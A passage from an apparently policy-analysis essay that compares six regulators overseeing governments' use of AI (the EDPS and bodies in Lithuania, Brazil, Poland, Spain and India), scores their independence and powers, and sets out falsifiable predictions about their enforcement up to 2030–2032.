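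Coordination is the best argument for some kind of central body. France plans to involve 14 authorities, and a company or citizen may not know which one to approach. A single authority can also speak for its country on the European AI Board, where the member states discuss enforcement. But a coordinator doesn't need enforcement powers. Ireland's planned AI office is meant to advise the other regulators and represent the country, while existing bodies enforce the law.

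These governments can cite the EU's AI Office, which is a unit of the European Commission. The comparison is weaker for AI that governments use, because the AI Office mainly supervises companies that develop general-purpose models. An overseer inside a ministry has a manageable conflict of interest when it deals with software firms, but a much more serious one when it has to stop a system that the same cabinet announced as a way to save money.

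### Six bodies compared

The table scores six bodies on the protections and powers that the earlier evidence suggests matter. A 2 means the law gives clear protection or power, a 1 means it is partial or untested, and a 0 means it is absent or the government controls it. The scores are judgements about legal rules and don't measure how well the bodies do their work.

| Body | Head's tenure | Budget | Own staff | Binding powers over public bodies | Access to secret systems | Outside legal backing |
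|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Data Protection Supervisor | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lithuania's telecom regulator | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Brazil's data protection authority | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Poland's AI commission | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spain's AI agency | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| India's Data Protection Board | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

**European Data Protection Supervisor.** Article 70 of the EU's AI Act makes the supervisor responsible for AI that the EU's own institutions use. Only the Court of Justice can remove the supervisor, who has a separate budget and can order an EU body to stop processing data. Lawmakers have still weakened one of the supervisor's orders. In January 2022 the supervisor ordered Europol, the EU's police agency, to delete data on people with no established link to crime. Within six months, the European Parliament and the national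 governments changed Europol's law so that the agency could keep using much of the data. The US Congress similarly changed the law to exempt the Tennessee Valley Authority's dam from the rules.

Lithuania gave AI oversight to its existing communications regulator, which EU telecom law requires to have a protected head and its own budget. Those guarantees exist for telecom decisions, but the same head now makes decisions about AI. The regulator scores only 1 on powers because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, and 1 on secrecy because no regulator has yet tested its right under the Act to see police systems.

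Brazil's data protection law gives the directors of its data protection authority four-year terms and limits the grounds for removing them. The authority can order public bodies to stop using data but can't fine them, and most processing for public security is outside its reach. Brazil faces some pressure from abroad to keep the regulator independent, because independence is one of the conditions for the free flow of personal data from the EU that the European Commission proposed in September 2025. The AI bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 gave the authority the task of coordinating other AI regulators. The scores don't depend on that bill because they are based on the authority's powers under privacy law.

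Spain set up its AI agency, AESIA, in 2023, the first of its kind in the EU. The agency is autonomous but attached to the digital ministry, and its founding decree makes the state secretary for digitalisation its president, so its head is a politician who leaves with the government. The draft law partly makes up for this by giving oversight of some of the most sensitive state uses of AI to other bodies, including the data protection authority.

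**India.** Under the 2023 privacy law, board members serve two-year terms. The central government can renew those terms and can exempt state bodies from the law. India has the weakest statute here by length of term, which Hanretty and Koop choose as their single test.

Adding up the scores would hide the main problem, because a strength in one column can't make up for a weakness in another. Poland's chair is hard to remove but can't inspect a system without staff who are free to do it. Brazil's authority can ban a system only if the law lets it inspect that system.

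### Predictions that could fail

Legal protection is only part of what an AI oversight body needs. The evidence suggests that heads who are legally protected from dismissal will mostly keep their jobs, and that bodies with their own staff and money will act against the state more often than those without. It also suggests that all of these bodies will act against companies first.

For the EU bodies, the end of 2032 is a reasonable deadline. It is five years after the high-risk duties start, which is long enough for an inquiry as slow as the Dutch one into childcare benefits. It is also after August 2030, the date by which the Act as adopted in 2024 required public bodies to make older systems comply. For Brazil and India, the deadline is the end of 2030, because their privacy laws apply sooner.

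| Body | Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| European Data Protection Supervisor | Issues at least one binding decision on AI at an EU police, border or asylum agency | No such decision |
| Lithuania's telecom regulator | Issues at least one binding decision against a public body over AI | No such decision |
| Poland's AI commission | The chair survives the next change of government, but the commission never orders a ministry or the national police to stop or change a system they defend | A new chair within six months of the change, or one such order |
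| Spain's AI agency | Gets a new director within six months of the next change of governing party, and never issues such an order to central government | The director is still in post after six months, or one such order |
| Brazil's data protection authority | Restricts at least one civilian state system, but doesn't stop any police facial recognition | No civilian order, or an order that stops a police system |
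| India's Data Protection Board | Doesn't order any central government body to stop an automated system | One such order |

Some of these predictions are safer than others. A change of government rarely brings a new agency head in Western Europe, so it would prove little if the Polish chair kept the job. The prediction about Lithuania is the riskiest because it assumes that a telecom regulator will act against a public body in a field that is new to it, when most regulators have found it easier to pursue companies. A decision against a town council would fulfil the prediction, and is more likely than one against a ministry.

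The predictions of inaction have a different weakness, because an overseer might issue no orders for a good reason. For example, Polish ministries might ask the commission for advice and drop their worst ideas. The EU database could help distinguish this from a failure of oversight. If it lists dozens of high-risk systems in Polish ministries, and journalists or auditors then find unlawful ones that the commission never examined, successful advice would be a poor explanation for the lack of orders.

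Comparing Poland with Lithuania comes closest to a test of whether an overseer needs its own staff and budget. Both countries gave one authority the main oversight job and are bound by the same EU law, but only Poland's authority relies on a ministry for its staff. Still, a comparison of two countries can't show much. Suppose the Polish commission has a 10% chance each year of issuing a binding order against a public body, and having its own staff and budget raises the Lithuanian regulator's chance to 20%. Over five years, the chance of at least one order is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) in Poland and 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) in Lithuania. Even with double the yearly rate, there is only a 40% chance that Lithuania's regulator issues an order and Poland's doesn't, and there is a 13% chance of the opposite.

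Comparing all 27 member states would be a much better test, because they start with the same rules at the same time but have chosen very different overseers. Researchers could compare countries where a telecom regulator, a ministry or a data protection authority leads, and check whether the more independent overseers act against public bodies more often. They would have to account for the rule of law, since countries that respect their courts may choose a ministry because they trust it. Denmark and Hungary both chose ministries, probably for different reasons. The reports on staff and money that governments must send the European Commission every two years could supply part of the data, if the Commission publishes them. The next ones are due in August 2027, four months before the high-risk duties begin.
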